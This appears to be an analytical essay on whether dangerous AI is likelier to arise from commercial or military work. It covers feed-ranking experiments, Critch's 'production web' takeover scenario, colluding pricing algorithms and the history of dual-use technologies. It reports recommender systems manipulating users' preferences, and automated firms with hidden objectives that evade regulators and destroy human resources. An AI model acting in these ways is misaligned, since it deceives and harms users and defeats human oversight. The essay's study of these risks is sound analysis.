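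A Berkeley team that included Russell and Micah Carroll, a co-author of Milli's, studied this incentive, mainly with simulated users. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports that some of the recommender systems in the study tried to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. The team also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that follow how a user's preferences would naturally change. A simulation can show that the incentive exists but not that real feeds have had this effect. The forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* calls Russell's claim "pretty bold and surprising" and asks what supports it.

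The claim holds on a real platform only if ranking by engagement favours content that people wouldn't choose for themselves, and that content changes them. The change must also make them more profitable, because otherwise nothing would train the software to cause it.

### What engagement ranking selects

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's ranking differed from users' own choices. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then judged all the tweets, with the two sets mixed together in random order.

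The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations, or SD, a measure of how widely values vary) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24 SD). Participants felt worse about those opponents after reading them (0.17 SD). They rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political choices lower (0.18 SD), so the ranking showed them political tweets they said they didn't want.

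Ranking posts by what users say they want would not fully solve the problem. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by users' stated preferences, the tweets shown were less angry and less partisan, but mostly because fewer came from the other political side and fewer were hostile towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. The study re-sorted only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had already selected, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might do better.

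Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a later study that supports the main finding. Researchers surveyed 715 users of X (formerly Twitter) about 19 basic values and compared their answers with two feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that annoy them, and the software then shows them more of the same.

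### Whether the feed changes people

The largest experiments found almost no change in attitudes. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, during the 2020 US election. They randomly chose some of the more than 20,000 consenting users on each platform and switched them to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, for three months.

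According to the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), switching to a chronological feed reduced uncivil posts on Facebook by 43% but increased posts from untrustworthy sources by 68.8%. Participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. Yet Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, disagreement over issues or affective polarisation (dislike of the opposing party).

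*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users that cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. That experiment, too, detected no change in any of its eight measures of attitudes.

These null results are weaker evidence than they look, partly because Facebook's feed algorithm changed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, many of them during the experiment's three months. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% over this period. Part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed may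 therefore have come from temporary safeguards. They could not say how large a part, because they could not match the two periods exactly and measured untrustworthy sources differently from Guess and colleagues.

The experiments also changed too little to test what social media does to a country. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) noted that they had ruled out effects on affective polarisation larger than about 0.03 SD. Polarisation in the United States had grown by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. But participants were treated for only about six weeks before the main survey, and their friends and families kept their usual feeds. Cunningham guessed that the full effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would detect. At 20 times, an effect just under 0.03 SD would become about 0.6 SD, more than half of the national rise.

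He still doubted that social media was the main cause. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, and between 1996 and 2012 it grew fastest among the groups least likely to be online. Cable television and talk radio also spread partisan material, and other countries with the same platforms show no consistent rise in polarisation.

An experiment on one person's feed also misses changes in what other people post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes American politicians who learned to be less civil because uncivil posts attracted more attention. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still sees their uncivil posts. The essay attributes such problems to platform design and human behaviour together, which makes it hard to say how much the software is to blame.

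Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a further reason for caution about the Meta results. In summer 2023 they paid American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. The final sample was 4,965 people, about a quarter of whom had already been using the chronological feed.

For this last group, switching the algorithm on shifted views about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely, for example, to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people already using it. Gauthier and colleagues traced the difference to the accounts people followed. The algorithm had led new users to follow conservative activists, whose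 posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. Removing an algorithm after years of use, as the Meta experiments did, may therefore come too late to reverse its influence.

This is the best evidence that a feed can have a lasting effect on people, but it doesn't closely match Russell's prediction. The algorithm had no significant effect on partisanship or affective polarisation, and it moved people in one political direction instead of towards whichever extreme was nearer. X was already promoting conservative posts more than liberal ones, so the owner's preferences could explain the result just as well as the pursuit of engagement could. People who had chosen the chronological feed may also respond differently from everyone else.

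### Whether division pays

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the ranking of specific content in people's X feeds instead of switching a whole algorithm on or off. They built a browser extension that re-ordered the feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The extension treated a post as harmful if it had at least four of these features.

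The experiment ran during the 2024 election campaign with 1,256 participants. After three days with an unchanged feed, one treatment group spent a week with the harmful posts pushed far down the feed, and another spent a week with extra ones inserted. Each had its own control group. On a scale from 0 to 100, warmth towards the opposing party rose by 2.11 degrees with fewer harmful posts and fell by 2.48 degrees with more. Piccardi and colleagues compared each shift to roughly three years of change in American polarisation. They did not test how long the shifts lasted. The effects on anger and sadness measured during scrolling had disappeared by the final survey.

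The change in the feed therefore affected users, but it did not significantly change how much they used X or how often they reposted or liked posts. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but harmful political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This counts against the last step in Russell's argument, because software that maximises engagement would gain little from promoting hostility in particular. However, an effect too small for the study to detect could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

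Northwestern University (2026) reports a similar result from a two-month experiment covering about 20 million posts. Its researchers designed a feed that reduced the influence of extreme and unusually frequent posters. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. If platforms can make feeds safer without making them less enjoyable, their owners can fix much of the problem whenever they choose.

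None of these studies tested whether the changes made users more predictable, or whether a deployed system had learned to change users for that reason. They support the more modest claims that engagement is a poor proxy for what people value and that feeds built on it can alter attitudes, though the changes in the American experiments were small.

### Facebook in Myanmar

A small average effect in the United States is weak evidence about the effect in a country on the edge of mass violence. In 2018 the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported on the army's campaign against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. The campaign had driven more than 700,000 people into Bangladesh since August 2017, and the mission called for senior generals to be investigated and prosecuted for genocide. It also called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate"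 in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and it judged the company's response slow and ineffective.

The mission didn't estimate how much the ranking algorithm had contributed. Hateful posts may reach a large audience because people share them, a company fails to remove them, or software promotes them. The mission mainly criticized the people spreading hatred and the company's failure to act. It asked for an independent examination of how far Facebook posts had led to real violence. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) went further and argued that Facebook's algorithms had actively amplified anti-Rohingya content. But no experiment like those on X compared different feeds in Myanmar at the time.

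The case is also hard to classify as commercial in origin, because soldiers carried out the killings while a civilian product spread hatred against their victims. It shows that a recommender system can play a part in an atrocity without general intelligence. It isn't an example of loss of control, because Facebook could have changed the feed or removed the posts, and the people who used the platform to incite hatred got what they wanted.

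### The production web

Critch's scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) ends in loss of control, though no single machine escapes. It begins with an ordinary product, software sold by several technology companies that studies a firm's finances and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff for them. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it.

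In Critch's scenario, the most automated firms negotiate faster and begin to trade mainly with one another. They include materials, property, construction and utility companies, along with manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside supplies, and Critch calls this network the "production web". One firm develops software that improves the management software, and within a few years machines have replaced nearly all the workers, who retire on generous terms.

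Each firm appears to maximise production, but its real objective lies in a large set of unreadable parameters that were tuned early on to reward productive business habits. The firms stop using banks because banks are slow, which deprives regulators of records. Competition law offers little help because it focuses on harm to consumers, who are getting plentiful goods at very low prices. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, the facilities are well defended and everyone depends on them. The firms eventually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, including farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

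Critch then changes the details to show that the ending doesn't depend on them. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too and regulators demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries have to follow or lose influence. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person usually rejoins them. Similarly, shutting down one company would have little effect, because a competitor would take its place. Critch therefore recommends reducing the competitive pressure as well as making individual AI systems safe.

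Competition alone doesn't produce Critch's ending. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could be as automated and efficient as its rivals, and it would have no reason to destroy the air its shareholders breathe. The firms' real objectives must also differ from those of their owners, as Critch's description of unreadable parameters implies. Competition would then explain why firms adopt such systems before anyone understands them, and why no firm can stop without falling behind. A weaker version is possible even with obedient systems, because each firm could serve its own shareholders while together they damaged something none of them owned, as companies that pollute already do.

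### Evidence from prices and warehouses

Pricing software gives some evidence that separate programs can produce a result nobody requested. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which each seller was a simple program that learned from its own profits. Each program recorded how well every price had worked in each situation and updated that record after every round. The programs couldn't communicate, and nobody instructed them to cooperate. After very many rounds, they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the others responded by cutting theirs, then gradually returned to the high price, so undercutting was unprofitable.

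Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those without. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. This suggests that the software weakened competition, since a tool that only helped a station judge demand should have helped a local monopolist too.

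The pricing programs are only partly comparable to the production web. They reached a collective outcome that their owners may never have discussed, and regulators would have trouble finding anyone who had agreed to fix prices. But the outcome was higher margins, which benefited the owners, and any of them could have switched the software off. The programs also learned to compete less, whereas competition drives Critch's story. If automated firms colluded in this way, they might restrict production instead of expanding it without limit.

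Logistics firms are closer to the physical side of the scenario. In July 2025, Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot and introduced DeepFleet, a set of AI models that coordinate the robots' movements. Amazon compared DeepFleet to a traffic management system and said it would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. DeepFleet operates in warehouses that Amazon controls, and Amazon's announcement did not say that it buys supplies, negotiates contracts or designs its successor, all of which the production web requires.

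### From narrow software to frontier models

The main objection to both accounts is that the systems are narrow and remain under their owners' control. A feed ranker can't design a pathogen, and a routing model can't act outside the warehouse. Meta's emergency changes in 2020 show that a company can alter a feed used by millions of people within weeks. However, Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees that the company later removed the safeguards for the sake of growth. An owner's control protects the public only if the owner chooses to use it, but a company that tolerates harm for profit poses a different problem from one that can't stop its software.

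One reply to this objection is that the same companies now build or finance much more general systems. Meta released the first of its Muse models in April 2026. xAI, which develops the Grok models, took over X in 2025. ByteDance, which created TikTok, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, also train large general-purpose models. Amazon has its own Nova models and has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

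This reply still supports a commercial origin, but for a different reason. General-purpose language models learn mainly from text and from judgements of their answers, so a company doesn't build one by enlarging a feed ranker or a routing system. Scaruffi's "descendant" of an advertising algorithm describes the source of the money better than it describes the software. Advertising and online sales pay for chips and engineers, and they bring a new model to an enormous number of users at once.

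Russell's mechanism could reappear if a company trained a chatbot to maximise the time people spent with it. Unlike a feed, which can only choose among other people's posts, a chatbot can write a message for one person and adjust it to their replies. The small effects in the feed experiments are therefore a poor guide to what such a chatbot might do. They are equally poor evidence that it would be catastrophic, since much more would have to happen for changes in people's opinions to lead to mass death.

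General-purpose models also make the production web more plausible, because they can write software and carry out business tasks across many industries. But the scenario no longer depends on logistics firms, since any frontier developer could supply the management software. The risk would depend on how many companies handed decisions over to the software and whether people could still take back control. Warehouses and factories would matter because they would let the software act in the physical world.

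The remaining argument is about the military share, q, more than the hazard ratio, r. Wealthy consumer companies lower q by adding to the number of civilian developers that might build a system capable of catastrophe. Their existing feeds and robots don't affect q, because they can't cause a catastrophe by themselves.

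## Where earlier dual-use technologies first appeared

No AI system has yet killed people on a mass scale, so nobody can estimate q or r from a record of AI catastrophes. Older dual-use technologies offer an indirect guide, but asking only where each one came from gives confusing answers, because often one group made the discovery, another turned it into something capable of mass harm, and a third did the harm.

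### Civilian discoveries that became weapons

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, chemists at a civilian research institute in Berlin, found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, an element little more than half as heavy. Lise Meitner, a physicist who had worked with them until she fled Germany that summer, and her nephew Otto Frisch explained that the uranium nucleus had split in two and released a great deal of energy. None of the four was looking for a weapon. Hahn and Strassmann published within weeks, and physicists in several countries soon showed that each split releases neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction.

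Building a bomb required a much larger organisation. Gross and Sampat (2023) recount in *America, Jump-Started* that early American government research on fission took place in university laboratories at Chicago, Berkeley and Columbia before it grew into the Manhattan Project. The US Army took charge in 1942, and contractors such as DuPont built enormous plants to produce the uranium and plutonium. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, less than seven years after Hahn and Strassmann's experiment, killing well over 100,000 people.

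Nerve agents began as insecticides. In late 1936 Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, made a compound later known as tabun. Compounds like it kill insects by blocking an enzyme that nerves need to stop signalling to muscles, and people have the same enzyme. A small spill made Schrader and his assistant ill. German companies had to report inventions of military value, so the army learned of tabun and arranged to mass-produce it. An IG Farben subsidiary ran the factory, which made about 12,000 tonnes during the Second World War. Germany never used tabun in battle, but Iraq did in its war with Iran in the 1980s. In 1988 Iraqi forces killed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja with mustard gas and nerve agents.

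The nerve agent VX came out of commercial pesticide research. In the early 1950s, Ranajit Ghosh and other chemists at the British company ICI discovered a new family of insecticides. ICI sold one of them, amiton, but soon withdrew it because it was too poisonous for farm use. British defence scientists at Porton Down studied these chemicals as weapons, and the US Army chose VX, one of the deadliest, for mass production. It is disputed whether any army has killed large numbers of people with VX, but assassins used it in 2017 to kill Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader.

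Fission and nerve agents both moved from civilian laboratories to armed forces, but they became dangerous at different stages. Hahn and Strassmann's sample could not have destroyed anything, and a deliberate military effort produced the bomb. The nerve agent tabun was lethal as soon as Schrader made it, and the army added factories, shells and a willingness to kill people with it.

Advanced AI could follow either pattern. If the most dangerous abilities arise as by-products of commercial development, as tabun did, the first dangerous system will probably be civilian. If they require years of work with no commercial use, a military programme is more likely to produce them. AI is more worrying than tabun in one respect, because anyone with the files and enough computers can copy a model, whereas a few grams of tabun were no threat to a city until someone built a factory.

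### Military research that reached civilians

Military needs drove much of the early work on electronic computing. Engineers at the British Post Office built Colossus to help break German ciphers, and it began work in early 1944. The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC under a US Army contract to calculate the paths of artillery shells. It was completed in 1945, and scientists first used it for calculations on the hydrogen bomb. But John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry had already built a smaller electronic machine at Iowa State College for a civilian purpose, solving systems of equations.

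Few people foresaw how large the civilian market for computers would become. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) cite a survey from the late 1940s in which the US Commerce Department estimated that the whole country needed about 100 mainframe computers. Once businesses began to buy computers in large numbers, their demand drove most later improvements. Computers have contributed to mass harm mainly indirectly, through their use in designing nuclear weapons.

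ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had similarly mixed origins. The Pentagon paid for it through ARPA, now called DARPA, and the first message passed between two Californian research centres in 1969. A private company built the switching equipment, and the users were mostly researchers who wanted to share computers. The network relied on packet switching, which cuts a message into blocks that can travel separately. Paul Baran had worked out the idea for the US Air Force, which wanted communications that could survive a nuclear attack. Donald Davies developed it independently at a civilian British laboratory. Although ARPANET's funding was military, its builders and everyday use made it closer to a university project.

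Public-key cryptography first appeared at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. It uses a pair of mathematical keys, one that anyone may use to encrypt a message and another, held by the recipient, that decrypts it. James Ellis of GCHQ proposed the principle in 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997, by which time American academics had rediscovered it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the principle in 1976, and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977.

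Anyone who classified the invention in 1990 would therefore have wrongly called it civilian, and counts that rely on public information can contain the same error. But the mistake would have mattered little in practice, because the world used the academics' version. Criminals later used that version to build ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that only the attacker's private key can recover them.

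### Worms and a stolen exploit

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released one that spread through the early internet. To avoid running twice on the same machine, the worm checked for an existing copy. Morris expected administrators to fake the result of that check, so he made the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. That rate was so high that copies piled up and made computers unusable. The usual rough estimate is that this happened to 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the network.

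Morris apparently wanted the worm to spread unnoticed, so his case is the closest in this history to loss of control. The incident began with a civilian and a design error, on a network that existed because of defence funding.

EternalBlue was code that exploited a flaw in a Microsoft Windows file-sharing feature to give an attacker control of a computer. Microsoft attributed it to the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a fix that many users had not yet installed. In May, the WannaCry worm used EternalBlue to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. In June, another worm, NotPetya, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. Both governments blamed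 the Russian military, and the White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion.

A commercial company wrote the flawed software, the NSA made the exploit, unknown people published it, and two foreign states apparently used it. The NSA's work ended up harming a hospital without the agency attacking it. A dangerous military AI model could likewise cause a catastrophe after someone stole it, and that catastrophe would still have a military origin. The value of r therefore depends as much on how well a programme protects its files as on how carefully it uses them.

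| Technology | Who made the discovery | Who made it capable of mass harm | Whose version did the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Civilian scientists, 1938 | The US Army's Manhattan Project, with universities and companies | US armed forces, 1945 |
| Tabun | IG Farben's insecticide research, 1936 | The German army, with IG Farben | Iraqi armed forces, 1980s |
| VX | ICI's insecticide research, early 1950s | British and American defence programmes | Assassins; use in war is disputed |
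| Public-key cryptography | GCHQ in secret, 1970–73, then American academics, 1976–77 | Criminals, as part of ransomware | Criminals and states, using the public version |
| Electronic computing | Mostly wartime military projects, with a university forerunner | Nuclear weapon designers, as a tool | None directly |
| ARPANET | Military-funded and civilian researchers, 1960s | Authors of worms, who used the network to spread them | Civilian networks that grew from it |
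| The Morris worm | A graduate student, building on earlier experiments | The same student, by mistake | The student's own, 1988 |
| EternalBlue | The NSA, exploiting a flaw in a commercial product | The NSA, then the authors of worms | North Korea and Russia, according to the US and UK, 2017 |

Civilians and government bodies made roughly equal numbers of the discoveries in the table. Only two of the technologies, fission and nerve agents, have directly killed thousands of people. Civilian laboratories discovered both, but armed forces caused those deaths.

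### How much civilian technology owes to defence money

Economists and historians call the movement of a technology from military research into civilian use spin-off, and the opposite movement spin-on. Computing and ARPANET are examples of spin-off. Fission and nerve agents are examples of spin-on, although they predate common use of the word. Stowsky (2005) titled his paper on the military's role in technology *From Spin-Off to Spin-On*, presenting spin-on as the newer pattern. Famous examples cannot show how strong either movement usually is, but two large statistical studies have measured the effect of defence research on civilian industry.

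Gross and Sampat examined the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised American weapons and medical research during the Second World War. Before the war, the federal government paid for very little research outside agriculture, and many academics disliked public funding because they feared it would limit their freedom. The Office then signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Scientists in universities and companies did most of the work, which included research on radar, rockets and penicillin. At the peak, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

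To measure the lasting effect, Gross and Sampat grouped American patents by county and technology, so that electronics patents from one county near Boston formed one group. They compared groups in which the Office had funded a large share of patents in the 1940s with groups in which it had funded none. Both had followed similar trends before the war, but by 1970 the most heavily funded groups were producing 40% to 50% more patents a year than the unfunded ones. Neither follow-up work on the wartime inventions nor later patents by the participating firms and inventors explained the gap. New firms had moved in or started up nearby, and each made the area more attractive to others.

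The American economics research organisation NBER summarised an earlier draft in *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs* (2020), which adds that growth was concentrated where inventors had already been patenting heavily in the same field. Wartime contracts enlarged a civilian base that the armed forces already depended on. Much of the American electronics industry can therefore be traced partly to military funding, but that doesn't make the industry's AI models military in origin.

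Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, asked whether government research money, and defence money in particular, replaces private research or encourages it. It could do either. A defence contract may hire away engineers whom a company needs, or it may pay for a laboratory that the company then uses for its own products. Their main data covered 26 industries in 26 wealthy countries from 1987 to 2009. In simplified form, their model is:

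**ln R(t) = α ln S(t − 1) + other factors**

Here R is the research that companies in an industry pay for themselves, S is the research that the government pays those companies to do, t is the year, and α is the percentage change in R that follows a 1% change in S. The other factors include the industry's output, the country's economic growth and lasting differences between industries.

Simply comparing public and private research spending could mislead, because governments may give money to industries that are already struggling or thriving. Moretti and colleagues therefore used changes in national defence research budgets, which tend to follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. They assumed that each industry would receive a fixed share of any national change, so aerospace would gain far more than textiles when a government rearms. They then attributed to public funding only the changes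 in private research that followed these predicted rises and falls.

The preferred estimate of α was 0.518, so a 10% rise in public funding led companies to spend about 5% more of their own money the next year. In separate data on French firms from 1980 to 2015, the estimate for individual firms was lower, at 0.119, possibly because a grant to one firm also encourages research by others in its industry.

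The additional private research that an extra dollar of public money brings in equals α × R/S, where R is private research spending, S is government research spending, and α is the percentage rise in R for each 1% rise in S. At the average values in the international data, $1 of public money led to about $6 of additional private research, which implies that companies were spending nearly twelve times as much as the government. In American aerospace in 2002, companies spent $5.3 billion and the government $4.3 billion, so the same formula gives only about 64 cents. Defence money therefore seems to bring in the most private money where the civilian side is already large.

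More military spending on AI would therefore not necessarily raise the military share of dangerous systems. If defence contracts encourage companies to do even more research for ordinary customers, the number of capable civilian systems could grow faster than the number of military ones. But the estimate should not be applied directly to AI, because the international data end in 2009 and leave out research inside government laboratories, where a secret programme might be.

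Moretti and colleagues found that public research money in one country also tended to raise private research in the same industry abroad. Critics of defence research argue that secrecy limits its benefits to others, but this finding is hard to explain if secrecy contains everything. Research that foreign companies funded themselves had no such effect, or a negative one. Moretti and colleagues suggested that governments may require publication or favour more basic work. They cautioned that their results do not show that defence research is the best way to promote innovation, since they did not compare it with other public research.

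*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) also casts doubt on the barrier between the military and civilian sectors. It used patents from organisations that serve the defence sector and, after controlling for other influences, found no statistically significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread. But inventors patent only work that they are willing to disclose eventually. Such data would not have included GCHQ's cryptography or the NSA's exploit, so the finding applies least to the projects that matter most for estimating a hidden military share.

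### Why electricity grew up in civilian hands

Ding and Dafoe argued that armed forces have to draw on civilian industry for general-purpose technologies. Economists use this term for technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, that keep improving, find many different uses across the economy, and bring most of their benefits when other technologies change to fit them. Civilians have many more uses for such a technology than soldiers do, so most of the talent, investment and improvement will be civilian, even if an army paid for some of the early work.

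Unlike electricity, nuclear fission has few military applications, and Ding and Dafoe noted that a country can keep a strong nuclear arsenal without a strong civilian nuclear industry. Government physicists and engineers working in closed facilities can do most of what the armed forces need. That arrangement would have worked badly for an army trying to adopt electricity, which was eventually used in searchlights, telephones, gun control, submarines, radar and the factories that made weapons.

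Their main evidence comes from the decades around the First World War. The American naval officer and inventor Bradley Fiske complained that sailors who became skilled in electricity left for civilian jobs, and wrote that Americans had invested many times more in electrical companies and university departments than in all the navy's ships. Britain, with a strong electrical industry, built an effective system of radio intelligence. Russia's electrical industry was weak, even though its army trained scientists, sponsored research, tested equipment and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Russian firms depended on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers, and could not make them when war stopped the imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, the Germans obtained Russian marching orders from poorly protected communications, and took about 100,000 Russian prisoners.

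Russia was poorer than Britain, which might by itself explain the gap. Ding and Dafoe tested this by looking at submarines, a narrow technology that spread at about the same time as electricity. Russia had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its best classes matched foreign ones. It had kept much closer to Britain in submarines than in electricity, as the theory predicts. The comparison is imperfect because the submarines relied on German engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledged that one historical case cannot establish a general rule.

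The history of electricity also shows how hard it is to predict a technology's harms. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected electric rays and machines that could kill an army at the flip of a switch, but these never appeared. Fiske, one of the best-informed people in the field, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". A forecaster who looked only for an electric weapon would have missed electricity's main contribution to mass killing, which was to help armies communicate and factories produce more guns, ships and aircraft.

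Ding and Dafoe drew the same lesson for AI, expecting the largest military effects to come from many modest improvements in logistics, intelligence and manufacturing. They thought these effects might take until around the 2050s if AI spread as slowly as electricity. The recent military uses of Claude don't by themselves refute that forecast, because first use can come well before widespread adoption. The British fleet had radio by 1900, but its network was still patchy in 1914. However, a model that takes instructions in ordinary language may require less retraining of staff than radio did, so widespread adoption could come sooner.

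The theory is relevant to q because it predicts that civilians will build most advanced AI, but it does not show that civilian AI would cause the catastrophe. Ding and Dafoe were explaining military power, and the deadliest use of a general-purpose technology may be military even if civilians develop it.

### How easily armed forces take over civilian technology

If armed forces depend on civilian AI, they must still get it into weapons, which is harder than many people assume. *Mapping the Innovation*, from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, reports that several governments in international talks feared that limits on autonomous weapons might hold back civilian innovation, because so much of the technology could be dual-use.

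Maaike Verbruggen argued in 2019 that civilian innovation plays a smaller part in autonomous weapons than is often assumed. According to a summary by Utrecht University, she found obstacles at each stage of bringing civilian technology into military use. Defence ministries often spend too little to make their slow purchasing procedures worth a company's trouble. Civilian and defence firms have different business practices and few personal connections. Some engineers refuse to help, as Google engineers did over the Pentagon's Project Maven. Armies must also adapt the software to conditions far less predictable than civilian life, and suitable training data are scarce.

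She did not claim that these obstacles are the same everywhere. In Israel, where military service is compulsory, about 90% of technology workers are veterans who understand what the armed forces need. The line between public and private bodies is less clear in China than in the United States, the country most research has examined. An estimate of how quickly armed forces could take over commercial AI therefore depends on the country.

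The World Economic Forum (2022) gave a more worrying account, warning that people can convert civilian drones into lethal autonomous weapons with openly published AI and small onboard computers, and that nobody could practically stop the code from spreading once it existed. Both accounts may be right, because they describe different users. Verbruggen's obstacles matter most to a professional military that insists on reliable weapons and legal purchasing. A militia willing to use a drone that often hits the wrong target can ignore many of those obstacles. Civilian technology may therefore reach careless users sooner than careful ones, which would increase the danger from misuse of civilian systems more than the danger from military programmes.

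Verbruggen's argument also implies that the harder a civilian product is to convert to military use, the stronger the case for calling the result military, because the defence programme must do more of the work itself. General-purpose models have probably eased the shortage of training data, but they have done less to make weapons reliable in combat.

Governments have tried to overcome such obstacles by funding commercial technologies that the armed forces want. *The Dual-Use Dilemma*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes one attempt, the Clinton administration's Technology Reinvestment Project, which also aimed to help American firms compete. It argues that political pressure made it hard to stop defence needs from displacing commercial ones. Funding intended to support spin-on can therefore shift a civilian project towards military goals before it has a product.

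### What decides the direction, and where AI fits

Civilian demand, which Ding and Dafoe emphasise, explains much of the history. Farmers bought insecticides, so chemical companies had a reason to search for new poisons. Armies and navies were early users of electric lights and motors, but homes, cities and factories offered a far larger market. The fission bomb had no civilian market. AI has an unusually wide one because the same model can write software, answer customers and summarise documents. In this respect AI is much closer to electricity than to the bomb, and companies will keep developing it whether or not armed forces ask them to.

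High cost favours governments mainly when companies don't expect sales to cover it. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, and no company would have spent that on a product it could not sell. The most advanced AI models are also very expensive, but investors have funded them because they expect sales to repay the money. If sales disappoint while costs keep rising, companies may not be able to afford the next generation, and governments would become more important. Under proposals for a new Manhattan Project for AI, the state would step in sooner, for strategic reasons.

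Secrecy limits civilian spin-offs more than it preserves a lead. Britain hid Colossus for about three decades, so the publicly known ENIAC had far more influence on the computer industry. GCHQ had a practical method of public-key cryptography only four years before academics found one. AI researchers long published most of their main ideas, which gave rivals and armed forces the same starting point. Leading companies now disclose less, which may slow rivals but doesn't turn a civilian lead into a military one. A secret government programme would have to match those companies without their public exchange of ideas, and theft could quickly end any lead it gained.

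AI most resembles nuclear weapons in its need for special materials. The Hiroshima bomb used an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and separating it required plants that governments could find and control. Advanced AI models need very large numbers of specialised chips that only a few factories can make. But the chips are ordinary commercial goods, and companies buy most of them, whereas governments owned the enriched uranium of the 1940s. A military that wants its own frontier model must compete with those companies for chips or take theirs.

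The chips also matter mainly while a developer is training a model or running many copies. A stolen model can work on far fewer of them, so in this respect AI is closer to EternalBlue than to a nuclear bomb, whose design is useless to a thief without uranium. Governments could therefore use the chip supply to influence who creates a frontier model, but would find it much harder to control who uses one afterwards.

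The civilian market and the ownership of chips both suggest that civilian developers will build dangerous AI first, as do high costs if the market covers them. Secrecy makes this conclusion less certain but does not reverse it. These factors are much better evidence of who will first build a dangerous system than of who will use it to cause harm. Civilian researchers discovered both fission and tabun, for example, but militaries then turned them into weapons.

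### How much a handful of cases can prove

The history contains very few events. Two technologies in the table directly caused thousands of deaths, and armed forces were responsible in both cases. That would happen a quarter of the time even if the true chance of a military culprit were only 50%. The cases are also not independent, because the Second World War shaped fission, tabun, computing and the American research system. AI may develop without a comparable war.

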